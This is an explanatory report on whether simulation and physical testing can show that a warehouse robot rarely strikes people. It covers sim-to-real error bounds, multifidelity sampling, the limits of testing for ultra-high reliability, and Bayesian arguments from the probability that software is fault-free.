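In Sohail and colleagues' camera-noise experiment, the simulator predicted safety in 59 comparisons, but the physical robot left the track in 28 of them (47%). The comparisons are not independent, since each of the 60 physical results appears twice. The physical track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may account for some of the failures the simulator missed. Still, among perturbations that caused failures in both settings, those that caused them sooner in simulation also tended to cause them sooner on the physical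 track (correlation 0.62).

Fremont and colleagues chose three track tests close to simulated failures. The car passed 4.1 to 5.9 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but 1.9 to 14.4 metres away in ten physical runs of those tests.

None of these experiments estimates the error in a simulated failure rate of one in a million. Doing so would require counting failures that rare on the physical system.

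### Letting the simulator choose the physical trials

A simulator with the wrong failure rate can still be a good guide to where failures happen. *Multifidelity importance sampling*, which Peherstorfer and colleagues published in 2016, uses a cheap model to choose the trials and an expensive one to supply the outcomes. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) gives a short recipe:

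1. Run the cheap model on a large number of scenarios from the operating distribution.
2. Collect the scenarios in which it predicts failure, and fit a probability distribution to them, such as a mixture of bell curves.
3. Draw new scenarios from that distribution and run the expensive model on each.
4. Calculate the usual weighted average from the expensive results.

The final average does not use the low-fidelity model's predictions. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) stresses that only the high-fidelity model determines what counts as a failure. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the low-fidelity model is poor, as long as the fitted distribution gives some probability to every possible failure. An inaccurate low-fidelity model makes the estimate noisier, and *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing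 approximation and sampling costs* (2020) notes that the number of samples needed depends directly on that model's accuracy. The method can also underestimate the failure probability while appearing precise, because a few hundred high-fidelity runs are unlikely to reach a failure region that the low-fidelity model misses.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) also uses the fast model's predictions. It corrects them with slower runs, as the makers did for dropped boxes, but samples dangerous scenarios more often.

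The 2018 survey describes another approach, which accepts the low-fidelity model's result unless it is close to the failure boundary, and only then runs the high-fidelity model. This works if the tester knows how large the low-fidelity model's error can be. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, one run that was safe by 3.35 metres in simulation was unsafe in reality. If they had used the track only for runs with a simulated margin of 3.35 metres or less, they would have skipped just one of their seven tests.

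These methods mostly come from engineering problems in which the system that can be run only a few times is itself a computer model. If that system is a physical robot, its makers also have to stage each scenario accurately, use a dummy that moves like a person, and know how often the scenario occurs in real work.

### What 300 staged trials would show

Suppose the simulator's strikes all fall in a set of scenarios *A* that makes up one mission in 1,000. For example, *A* might contain the missions in which someone steps out from behind a tall load while the robot is turning. The makers draw 300 scenarios from *A*, in the proportions in which they really occur, and stage them physically. The robot never hits the dummy. By the zero-failure formula, its strike rate within *A* is at most 0.99%, so the contribution of *A* to the overall rate is at most

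0.001 × 0.99% = 0.99 strikes per 100,000 missions

That is just inside the owner's limit. The same number of ordinary missions gives a bound a thousand times higher, so this is a very large gain. But the overall rate has two parts:

*p* = P(*A*) × (strike rate in *A*) + [1 − P(*A*)] × (strike rate elsewhere)

The staged trials provide no information about the second part. To meet the owner's limit, the makers have to assume that the robot strikes someone elsewhere at most about once in 16 million missions. With 600 clean staged trials, they could allow about one in 200,000 elsewhere, but demonstrating even that would take about 600,000 ordinary missions.

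They could instead assume that *A* contains at least a share *R* of all real strikes. The overall rate is then at most *A*'s contribution divided by *R*. If *R* is two thirds, 300 clean trials give a bound of 1.5 per 100,000, and about 450 would meet the limit. This assumption is weaker than assuming that almost no strikes occur outside *A*, but the makers have no strikes from which to estimate *R*.

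The makers can also choose a larger set and assume less about the rest. The shares in the second-to-last column are invented, except for the first and last.

| Scenarios to test physically | Assumption about all other scenarios | Share of missions | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator predicts a strike | The simulator misses almost no strikes | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| The simulated robot passes within half a metre of someone | Strikes almost never occur where the simulated clearance is larger | 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
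| A person comes within the robot's physical reach | The robot cannot hit someone out of reach | 1 in 5 | 60,000 |
| All missions | None | All | 300,000 |

The third assumption is almost true by definition, but the first depends entirely on the simulator. The number of trials saved is proportional to the share of the operating distribution that the makers are willing to declare safe without testing.

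The makers also need evidence for the share of missions that belong to *A*. If observers watched 100,000 ordinary missions and found 100 in *A*, the 95% upper bound on that share would be 1.18 in 1,000. The makers would then need about 18% more staged trials, and somewhat more than that to have 95% confidence that both bounds hold.

### Searching for disagreement

If the main worry is failures the simulator doesn't predict, the makers should also run physical trials where it predicts safety. Chandra Shekar and colleagues did this for the J-turn, but to protect the car and its surroundings, they chose conditions in which the simulator predicted a safe turn well within the car's limits. Their two successful runs are little evidence about other conditions, and the team recommends adding physical trials where the simulated success rate was low.

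*Mind the Gap!* describes a more selective approach, which uses the uncertainty of the controller's neural network to choose physical trials. The simulated car passed 86 tests with corrupted images. The researchers ran all 86 on the physical car too, then calculated what they would have found by running only the 42 selected by uncertainty. The physical car failed 21 of those 42 and 4 of the other 44, so running only the selected tests would have saved about 13 hours and found 21 of the 25 failures that the simulator had missed.

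Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, choose trials one batch at a time. Their method starts with a few trials of the real system, or a stand-in for it, and trains a small model to predict the outcomes of further trials. For each candidate scenario, the method uses the control-variate formula to combine these predictions with simulated results from similar scenarios. It favours scenarios that differ from those already tested and in which the system is likely to fail. After each batch, it retrains the model on the new results.

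The new method reportedly found up to twice as many failures as competing methods in the same number of trials. Only one of the four tasks used a physical robot, a four-legged machine following speed commands, and the gain there was much smaller. In 30 trials, the new method exposed a failure about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the best-known competing method. It also found severe failures that the competitor missed. With only two repetitions of the experiment, neither result is very certain.

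The study also measured how informative the low-fidelity system was among failures. In a driving task, that system played back recorded traffic, while the high-fidelity system simulated how the car's actions affected what happened next. In failure regions, the correlation between the playback results and the learned predictions of the simulation results was only about 0.15. With a correlation that low, the control-variate formula removes about 2% of the variance, and the playback results barely helped. In a task that paired real street images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and adding the synthetic results raised the share of failures that the learned model detected from 18% to 49%.

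A guided search can still miss isolated regions. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a search that began with extreme conditions and then followed the boundary between success and failure in their simulated J-turns. It stopped after 631 of the 1,152 runs and found 181 of the 195 acceptable ones. The 14 it missed all lay in two small pockets surrounded by failures, which the team knew about only because it had also run every test. A pocket of failures surrounded by successes would be just as easy to miss.

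The makers would also need a graded score to guide the search, because nearly every trial will end without a strike. On a grasping task scored only as success or failure, a version of Parashar and colleagues' method that did not favor unfamiliar scenarios did about as well as choosing at random. If the score were the robot's smallest distance to the dummy, the makers could look for scenarios in which the physical robot comes much closer than the simulated one, even if it never touches the dummy.

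## Can a measured limit on simulator error carry a simulated guarantee to the physical system?

If the makers record how close the robot comes to people, and not only whether it hits anyone, they can try to put a limit on the simulator's error in that distance. Suppose the simulated robot always stops at least 30 cm short of a person, and the physical robot never needs more than 20 cm of extra stopping distance. The physical robot then always stops at least 10 cm short. The simulator can be wrong in every mission without affecting this conclusion, provided its error never exceeds 20 cm. In general,

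smallest real margin ≥ smallest simulated margin − largest difference between the two

In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) tried this on a physical four-legged robot. They scored how well its walking speed followed a command, with a positive score meaning that it met the requirements. The lowest average score in simulation was 0.014. The largest average difference between simulated and physical scores was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a stone ramp. The laboratory score could therefore be as low as 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, and the worst laboratory run did fail, with a score of −0.045. A draining battery probably caused the failure.

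The negative bound means only that Akella and colleagues could not rule out failure, though they treat it as a prediction of failure. A guarantee would have required a simulated margin of at least 0.105.

### How a one-step error grows

Comparing whole missions is slow, so many researchers compare a single time step, often a fraction of a second, and work out how the error accumulates.

Suppose the simulated robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops after one second and one metre. The physical robot's brakes are 10% weaker. After a step of 0.1 seconds, it is only 1 mm ahead of the simulated robot and 2 cm per second faster. But the speed error grows with every step, so the position error grows faster and faster. It is *k*² mm after *k* steps, which is 10 cm when the simulated robot stops. The physical robot is still moving then and travels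 about another centimetre. The simulated margin therefore has to be just over 11 cm, more than 100 times the one-step position error.

How fast errors grow depends on the system. If each step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by at most *a*, the error after *k* steps is at most

δ(1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ⁻¹)

A controller that steers back towards its planned path might have *a* = 0.9, in which case the total never exceeds 10δ. With *a* = 1.1, the limit is 16δ after 10 steps and about 1,160δ after 50. Instead of calculating this growth, a tester can add a disturbance of size up to δ to every simulated step and require the controller to stay safe under every possible series of these disturbances.

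### The largest error in *N* random trials

The makers still have to find δ, and no finite number of random trials is certain to include the largest error. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use a probabilistic limit instead. They draw *N* random combinations of state and command, run each on the hardware for one step, and record the largest error, Λ. The error in a new random trial is then at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence

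1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

This is the zero-failure formula, with a large error counted as the failure instead of a strike. Λ is too small only if the errors in all *N* trials stayed below the size that a random trial's error exceeds with probability ε.

The team tested the method on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modeled both kinds of robot as a simple vehicle that drives and turns. On the Robotarium, 600 observations gave an error limit of Λ = 0.198, which should hold in at least 99.5% of steps, with 95% confidence. As expected, this limit was above the 99.5% cut-off estimated from 2,400 observations. For the four-legged robot, 100 observations gave a limit for 97% of steps.

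Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances of up to Λ to the model and looked for controllers with a simulated success rate of at least 99%. The chosen controllers completed 40 further runs on the Robotarium and 10 on the four-legged robot without a failure. This is a good result for controllers that nobody had tuned on the hardware, but with so few runs, the upper bounds on the failure rates are still 7% and 26%, respectively.

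The one-step limit is much weaker over a whole run. The simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps, so a limit that holds in 99.5% of steps could be exceeded about once per run. It also applies only to states and commands drawn the same way as those in the test, and a controller that avoids obstacles may produce quite different ones.

Random disturbances also tend to cancel out. In the braking example, if each step's speed error were a random value between −2 and +2 cm per second, the position error after one second would typically be about 2 cm. Weak brakes cause a speed error in the same direction at every step, so the position error reaches 10 cm. Wet floors, heavy loads and draining batteries also have persistent effects. A controller can therefore pass a simulation with random disturbances and fail on a robot whose one-step errors are no larger.

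For the warehouse owner's limit, ε has to be one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials to show at 95% confidence. If each trial is a whole mission, the makers could use those missions to test the owner's limit directly, without the simulator. Dividing missions into steps doesn't reduce the number of missions needed. A ten-minute mission with ten steps per second has 6,000 steps, so a limit of one in 100,000 per mission requires about one in 600 million per step. Showing that takes 1.8 billion steps, or 300,000 missions, even if every step counts as an independent trial.

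A more detailed error limit can take even more trials. The theorem behind the method allows a tester to fit *d* numbers instead of one, but the guarantee is then the same as for a test with *d* − 1 failures. The makers would need about 630,000 trials to set separate limits for sideways, forward and turning errors. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) fits sets of disturbances so that a model covers every measured trajectory, and tests this on data from an industrial robot. Its guarantees for new trajectories also depend on how many quantities are fitted.

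### Assuming that the error changes smoothly

The makers can avoid 300,000 trials if they are willing to assume that the simulator's error cannot change too abruptly between similar states. Mathematicians call this *Lipschitz continuity*. If the error changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between states, the largest tested error is *E*, and every state lies within a distance *r* of a tested one, then

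error at any state ≤ *E* + *Lr*

Suppose the makers run braking tests at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second, and the simulated stopping distance is never off by more than 8 cm. Every speed in that range is within 0.25 metres per second of a tested one, so if the error changes by at most 10 cm for each metre per second, it is at most 8 + 10 × 0.25 = 10.5 cm across the whole range. This limit has no ε in it, provided that repeated tests at the same speed agree.

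The number of tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Covering every combination of ten values each of speed, load, turning rate, floor friction, tyre wear and battery charge takes a million tests.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, 2024) call the limit on simulator error a *simulation-gap function* because it can vary with the state and command. They test a grid of states, fit a simple formula that is at least as large as the error at every grid point, and add the smoothness allowance *Lr*. For a pendulum, a grid five times finer reduced the largest limit on the angular velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056.

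*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the formula with a neural network, because a badly chosen formula makes the limit too loose. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extends the method to simulators with random noise.

These three studies used no hardware. Their "real" data came from the physics simulators Gazebo and PyBullet, and their "simulation" was a few equations. The results therefore put a limit on the difference between two models, and the papers assume that the more detailed one is close to reality. The 2024 paper claims "100% correctness guarantees", but the team estimated *L* from a finite set of runs, so even the guarantee about Gazebo depends on that estimate.

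Collecting the same data on hardware would be very difficult. The 2024 grid for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, covered a floor of 10 by 10 metres, every heading and 441 commands. At the stated spacing, covering this grid would take at least 100 billion one-step runs, or more than 30 years of driving. The team reports 7.3 hours of computing, perhaps because a robot on a flat simulated floor behaves the same everywhere, so most positions need no separate run.

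The published limits are also surprisingly large compared with the distance the robot can drive in one step.

| Robot and year of study | Source of "real" data | Length of step | Limit on position error, per axis | Farthest the robot can drive along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotarium, 2022 | Hardware | 0.033 s | 0.198 (metres and radians combined) | 0.7 cm |
| TurtleBot, 2024 | Gazebo | 0.01 s | about 6 cm | 1 cm |
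| Robot that can drive sideways, 2025 | Gazebo | 0.3 s | about 31 cm | 30 cm |
| TurtleBot, 2026 | Gazebo | 0.01 s | about 11 cm | 1 cm |

(The 31 cm comes from putting the 2025 paper's constants into its formula. For the 2026 study, the same calculation gives about 2 cm, not the published 11.)

If errors this large always pushed the robot towards an obstacle, it could not drive away, so no controller could guarantee to avoid a collision. The three papers nevertheless describe controllers designed to tolerate these errors, but they omit most details of the design, so it is unclear how the controllers do this. In the Gazebo examples from 2024 and 2025, the robot hit an obstacle when its controller ignored the gap and reached its target when the controller allowed for it.

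When Sangeerth and colleagues ran the 2024 controller 1,000 times in Gazebo with random noise, it collided in 44 runs. Their new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. But the 95.95% guarantee they report for it covers only the average path, which can stay clear of a shelf even when some individual runs hit it. The proof also limits the sampling error at each state separately, but the controller needs those limits to hold at all the grid points at once.

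### Contact and switching

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a robot rolling across a dry floor. It fails when the robot touches something, its wheels lock, or its software switches to another mode, because a tiny change in the starting state can then cause a large change in the error.

Suppose braking on a 20 cm oil patch in an aisle adds 30 cm to the stopping distance. If the makers test the brakes every 50 cm along the aisle, they have a 60% chance of missing the patch. If they miss it, all the tested errors would be small and similar, so the estimated *L* would be small too. The makers would report a limit of about 10 cm, with no sign in their data that the true error could be 30 cm or more.

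They could choose a much larger *L* as a precaution. If the extra 30 cm appears over 1 mm of floor at the edge of the patch, *L* is 300 cm per centimetre. To keep the smoothness allowance to 2.5 cm, they would then have to test every 0.17 mm, or about 300,000 times in a 50-metre aisle.

Engineers can also model each kind of contact separately. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, had two physical robot arms hit a rigid surface at seven speeds, five times each. Their model has one set of equations for free movement and another for contact, with uncertainty in each and more at the switch between them. They look for the smallest uncertainty that covers all the measurements. This suits a factory robot that presses on a known surface, but the warehouse makers would have to list every kind of contact in advance,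 including ones that have never happened.

Smoothness is more plausible for averages, because an average over many missions can change gradually even if individual missions switch suddenly between safe and unsafe. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) assumes that a policy's average safety cost changes smoothly with the environment. The real cost is then at most the limit used in training plus *L* times the error in estimating the real environment, where *L* bounds how fast the cost changes with the environment. But if the cost is the strike rate, *L* times that error has to be below one in 100,000.

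### Compared with counting failures

A physical strike requires either a small simulated margin or a large simulator error, so for any chosen margin *M*,

*p* ≤ P(simulated margin below *M*) + P(simulator error at least *M*)

With 300 paired missions and no assumption about the errors, the 95% bound on the last term is at best 1%, the same as when the makers count strikes. To get a tighter bound, they have to use the sizes of the errors.

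Suppose the errors in the robot's distance from people average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 cm. If they follow a normal distribution, they exceed 17 cm only once in 100,000 missions, so a simulated margin of 17 cm would satisfy the owner. If the makers assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality requires a margin of 316 standard deviations, or 12.6 metres, which is impractical in a warehouse. The 17 cm margin therefore depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond the errors seen in 300 missions.

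Measuring errors has two practical advantages over counting strikes. The makers can measure braking errors in an empty hall, where nobody can get hurt. A limit on one-step errors also describes the robot's mechanics, so it remains valid after the controller is retrained, as long as the new controller stays within the tested states and commands. If the makers relied on a count of missions without a strike, they would have to restart it after retraining.

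In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train policies in simulation but bound each policy's safety cost using only data from the real environment. A poor simulator therefore increases the amount of real data they need, but it cannot make the bound wrong.

The error limits in this section also cover only the robot's motion. Akella and colleagues could read the true positions of their robots, whereas a warehouse robot has to detect people with its own sensors. If its camera misses a worker, the robot may not brake at all, and an 11 cm allowance for weak brakes will not prevent a collision.

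## Why has ultra-high reliability been judged impossible to demonstrate by testing?

At ten minutes per mission, the warehouse owner's limit is about one strike in 17,000 hours, which is modest by aviation standards. The most critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not consider this requirement excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

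Engineers say a system has *ultra-high reliability* if it fails less than about once per ten million hours. Two papers published in 1993, one of them by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argued that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate this for complex software.

### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli, like Ladkin and Littlewood, treat software failures as random because inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). If each input has a probability *p* of causing a failure and the system handles *K* inputs per hour, the failure rate is about *Kp* per hour, and the Poisson formula for continuously running systems applies.

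One ultra-high reliability requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Testers who treat the system as a black box, recording only whether it fails, would have to run it for about that long to expect a single failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
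| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even 114 years would not be enough for a 95% bound. By the rule of three, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies of such a system.

They allow one exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. The expected test time is the number of inputs per mission, times the test time per input, divided by the permitted failure probability. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one with an input every hour needs 32 years, and one with an input every month needs 16 days. Ashmore's eight-minute test of software that must fail at most once in a million uses relied on the same effect.

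Butler and Finelli don't expect this to help much with real-time control. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody also has to check each answer.

### Fixing faults along the way

Programs usually improve during testing because engineers fix the faults they find. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate from past failures to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, which nobody has tested for long.

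Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the results fairly well, and each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

At ten inputs per second, the flight requirement allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, engineers would meet this requirement after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of running time. Across the six programs in the experiment, the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

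Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Increasing the total test time twelvefold raised the estimated mean time to failure only 3.7-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

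### Three versions that vote

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing several copies of a part. They can do something similar with software by having three teams write separate versions and using the majority output.

Suppose each version fails once in a million executions, which is rare but testable. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Ordinary testing of each version would then seem to establish ultra-high reliability.

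The calculation holds only if failures are independent. If they aren't, the chance of a system failure in one hour could be anything from zero to about 0.5%. (Butler and Finelli give a rougher upper limit of 1%.) Hardware parts with separate casings and power supplies may well fail independently, but programmers working separately can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

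Littlewood and Miller explained this by the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in a million inputs, but the pair actually fails together once in 10,000.

Testing cannot establish that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and simultaneous failures happen once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence predicts, a century of testing would probably include no simultaneous failure.

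Redundancy can still be useful. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that Airbus aircraft have flown for many years with separately developed versions of their flight-control software, apparently without a critical failure in the systems built this way. But a designer can't prove the benefit in advance by multiplying failure rates.

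### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. They start with a prior distribution for the failure rate, update it on the clean record, and calculate the chance of another *t* hours without failure. For an observer who initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the answer is

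*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, so a system needs a billion clean hours of testing to have an even chance of running cleanly for another billion. For the warehouse robot, 300 clean missions give an even chance of another 300, but only a 0.3% chance of another 100,000.

With this prior, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* clean missions, the same as the rule of three gives. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of automated driving, concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads. It criticizes the use of Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near zero. For the warehouse robot, that prior would cut the required missions from 300,000 to about 192,000 without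 any new evidence.

A strong prior can reduce the amount of testing much further, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

### Evidence that there is no fault

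The best reply to these arguments is that engineers know more about a system than its test results. They know how complicated the design is, how the developers checked it, and what has been proved about it. They can rarely tell from this evidence whether the failure rate is one in a million or one in a billion, but it may give them good grounds for believing that a particular kind of fault is absent.

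Littlewood and Rushby call software *perfect* if it will never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it operates. This is not the same as matching its written specification, which may itself be wrong. The *probability of perfection* is the assessor's probability that the software has this property. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, relate it to the chance of *T* uses without a failure:

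P(no failure in *T* uses) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(no failure in *T* uses, if imperfect)

The chance of no failure is therefore at least the probability of perfection, however large *T* is. Bertolino and Strigini consider a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its service life. Even if a critical system fails only once in 10 million flights, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure over that life. If an assessor is 90% sure that the system is perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 10%, even over a billion flights.

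### The least favourable prior

An assessor who is 90% sure that the warehouse robot has no fault that could lead to a strike still needs a prior for the other 10%, and can easily choose one that seems cautious but isn't.

Suppose the assessor assumes that, if the robot is faulty, every strike rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that this kind of prior can be far too optimistic. It seems very pessimistic because it implies that a faulty robot would hit someone in half its missions on average, but 300 clean missions rule out nearly all of those rates and leave the assessor 99.96% sure that the robot meets the owner's limit.

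*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao used to study correlated tests, doesn't require assessors to specify a complete prior, which they usually find hard to do. Assessors state only partial beliefs, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

For the robot, the only stated belief is the 90%. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% at a strike rate just above the owner's limit *L*. A rate below *L* would satisfy the owner, and a much higher one would make a clean record less likely, so the clean missions would count more strongly against it. After *n* clean missions, the confidence that the robot meets the limit is therefore at least

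0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *L*)ⁿ]

If *L* is one in 100,000, this probability reaches 95% after about 75,000 missions, when (1 − *L*)ⁿ falls to 0.474. The first 300 missions raise it only from 90% to 90.03%.

| Initial belief that there is no fault | Confidence after 300 clean missions | Clean missions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.1% | 294,000 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 156,000 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 75,000 |
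| 95% | 95.0% | none |

This 95% is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in the rule of three, and it is only as sound as the assessor's initial belief that the robot meets the limit. An assessor who starts below about 49% would need more missions than the rule of three requires, and one who starts at zero would never gain any confidence by this method, however many clean missions the robot completed.

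The number of missions needed is still inversely proportional to the limit. For Butler and Finelli's flight requirement, a 90% initial belief would reduce the time to test 10,000 copies from about 340 years to 85.

Strigini and Povyakalo calculated the chance of future operation without failure, which has a different least favourable prior. If an assessor is 50% sure that a system used in a fleet of cars has no dangerous fault, then after one year without failures, the chance of a second is at least 80%. If the assessor is initially 90% sure that the warehouse robot has no such fault, then after 300 clean missions, its chance of completing the next 100,000 without a strike is about 90%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave 0.3% for the same record, so the higher figure comes almost entirely from the initial belief.

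If the robot strikes someone because of a design fault, the assessor can no longer believe that it has no such fault. Nothing else the assessor has stated limits the strike rate, so the conservative confidence falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers would normally withdraw such a product until they had found the fault.

### Where does the 90% come from?

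An assessor might base the 90% on the company's earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. The eight products would have to resemble the new one, and the assessor would have to know that none of them had a dangerous fault. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that nobody can know this. Years of operation can only show that any remaining fault rarely causes failures.

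They suggest replacing perfection with a very low failure rate, which changes the calculation for the robot only slightly. If the assessor is 90% sure that the strike rate is at most one in a million, reaching 95% confidence in the owner's limit takes about 83,000 clean missions instead of 75,000. The makers' simulator predicts one strike per million missions. The makers could base the 90% on this prediction only if they were already 90% sure that the simulator missed almost no real strikes, and their 300 physical missions can't justify that confidence.

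The 90% could also come from statistics on inspections and proofs. If similar projects usually contained two dangerous faults before verification, and verification removed 95% of such faults, an average of 0.1 would remain. The chance that none remained would be about 90% if faults arise and escape detection independently. However, Bertolino and Strigini wrote in 1998 that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics, and Strigini and Povyakalo wrote in 2013 that the evidence was still not widely available. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to test this reasoning. They noted that standards for safety-critical software cannot be judged by counting faults or failures, because such software should have almost none.

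Running the robot is a poor check on the assessor's initial 90% belief. A robot that strikes someone once in 100,000 missions would have a 99.7% chance of completing 300 missions without a strike, and about a 47% chance of completing 75,000. If the initial belief should have been 80%, the confidence after 75,000 clean missions would be 89%, not 95%. Clean missions may not even raise confidence that the robot is perfect, because a fault might cause failures too rarely for any test to reveal. Some earlier methods assumed that every fault causes failures at some minimum rate, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that this is hard to demonstrate.

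Tests are much better at exposing a badly wrong reliability claim than at confirming ultra-high reliability. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have revealed it. The space shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that had more than a 1% chance of causing an error each time the system started.

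### A simple emergency stop

Bertolino and Strigini think a claim of more than 90% can be plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a narrow class of failures that developers have rigorously ruled out. A warehouse robot that uses a neural network to recognize people meets neither condition, and few people, if any, would be 90% sure that it would never overlook a worker.

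The makers could instead claim perfection for a separate emergency stop. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, far too many to claim it was perfect, and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor.

Let *p*(A) be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and *p*(B) the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple system always fails when the complex one does. Then

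P(both fail) ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B)

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't depend on the input. Once both probabilities are known, a failure of the complex system on one demand gives no further information about whether the simple system is perfect. Two failure rates can't be multiplied this way, because a hard input can make two imperfect programs fail together.

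If the robot's main controller would cause a strike in one mission in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the emergency stop is imperfect, the probability of a strike is at most one in 100,000 per mission. The makers could demonstrate the one-in-1,000 figure with about 3,000 trials without a strike, using a dummy and leaving the emergency stop switched off.

The assessor doesn't know the two probabilities exactly, however, and the same misunderstanding could make both worse. The designers might have assumed that people always stand upright, or both systems might rely on a sensor that can't see past an overhanging load. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* that a common cause defeats both:

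P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*(A) × *p*(B)

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for *C*, which equals the owner's entire limit. A smaller *C* would need its own evidence. They also report that British assessors commonly reject claims of failure probabilities below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about the system's basic requirements always remains.

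### Recent work on self-driving cars

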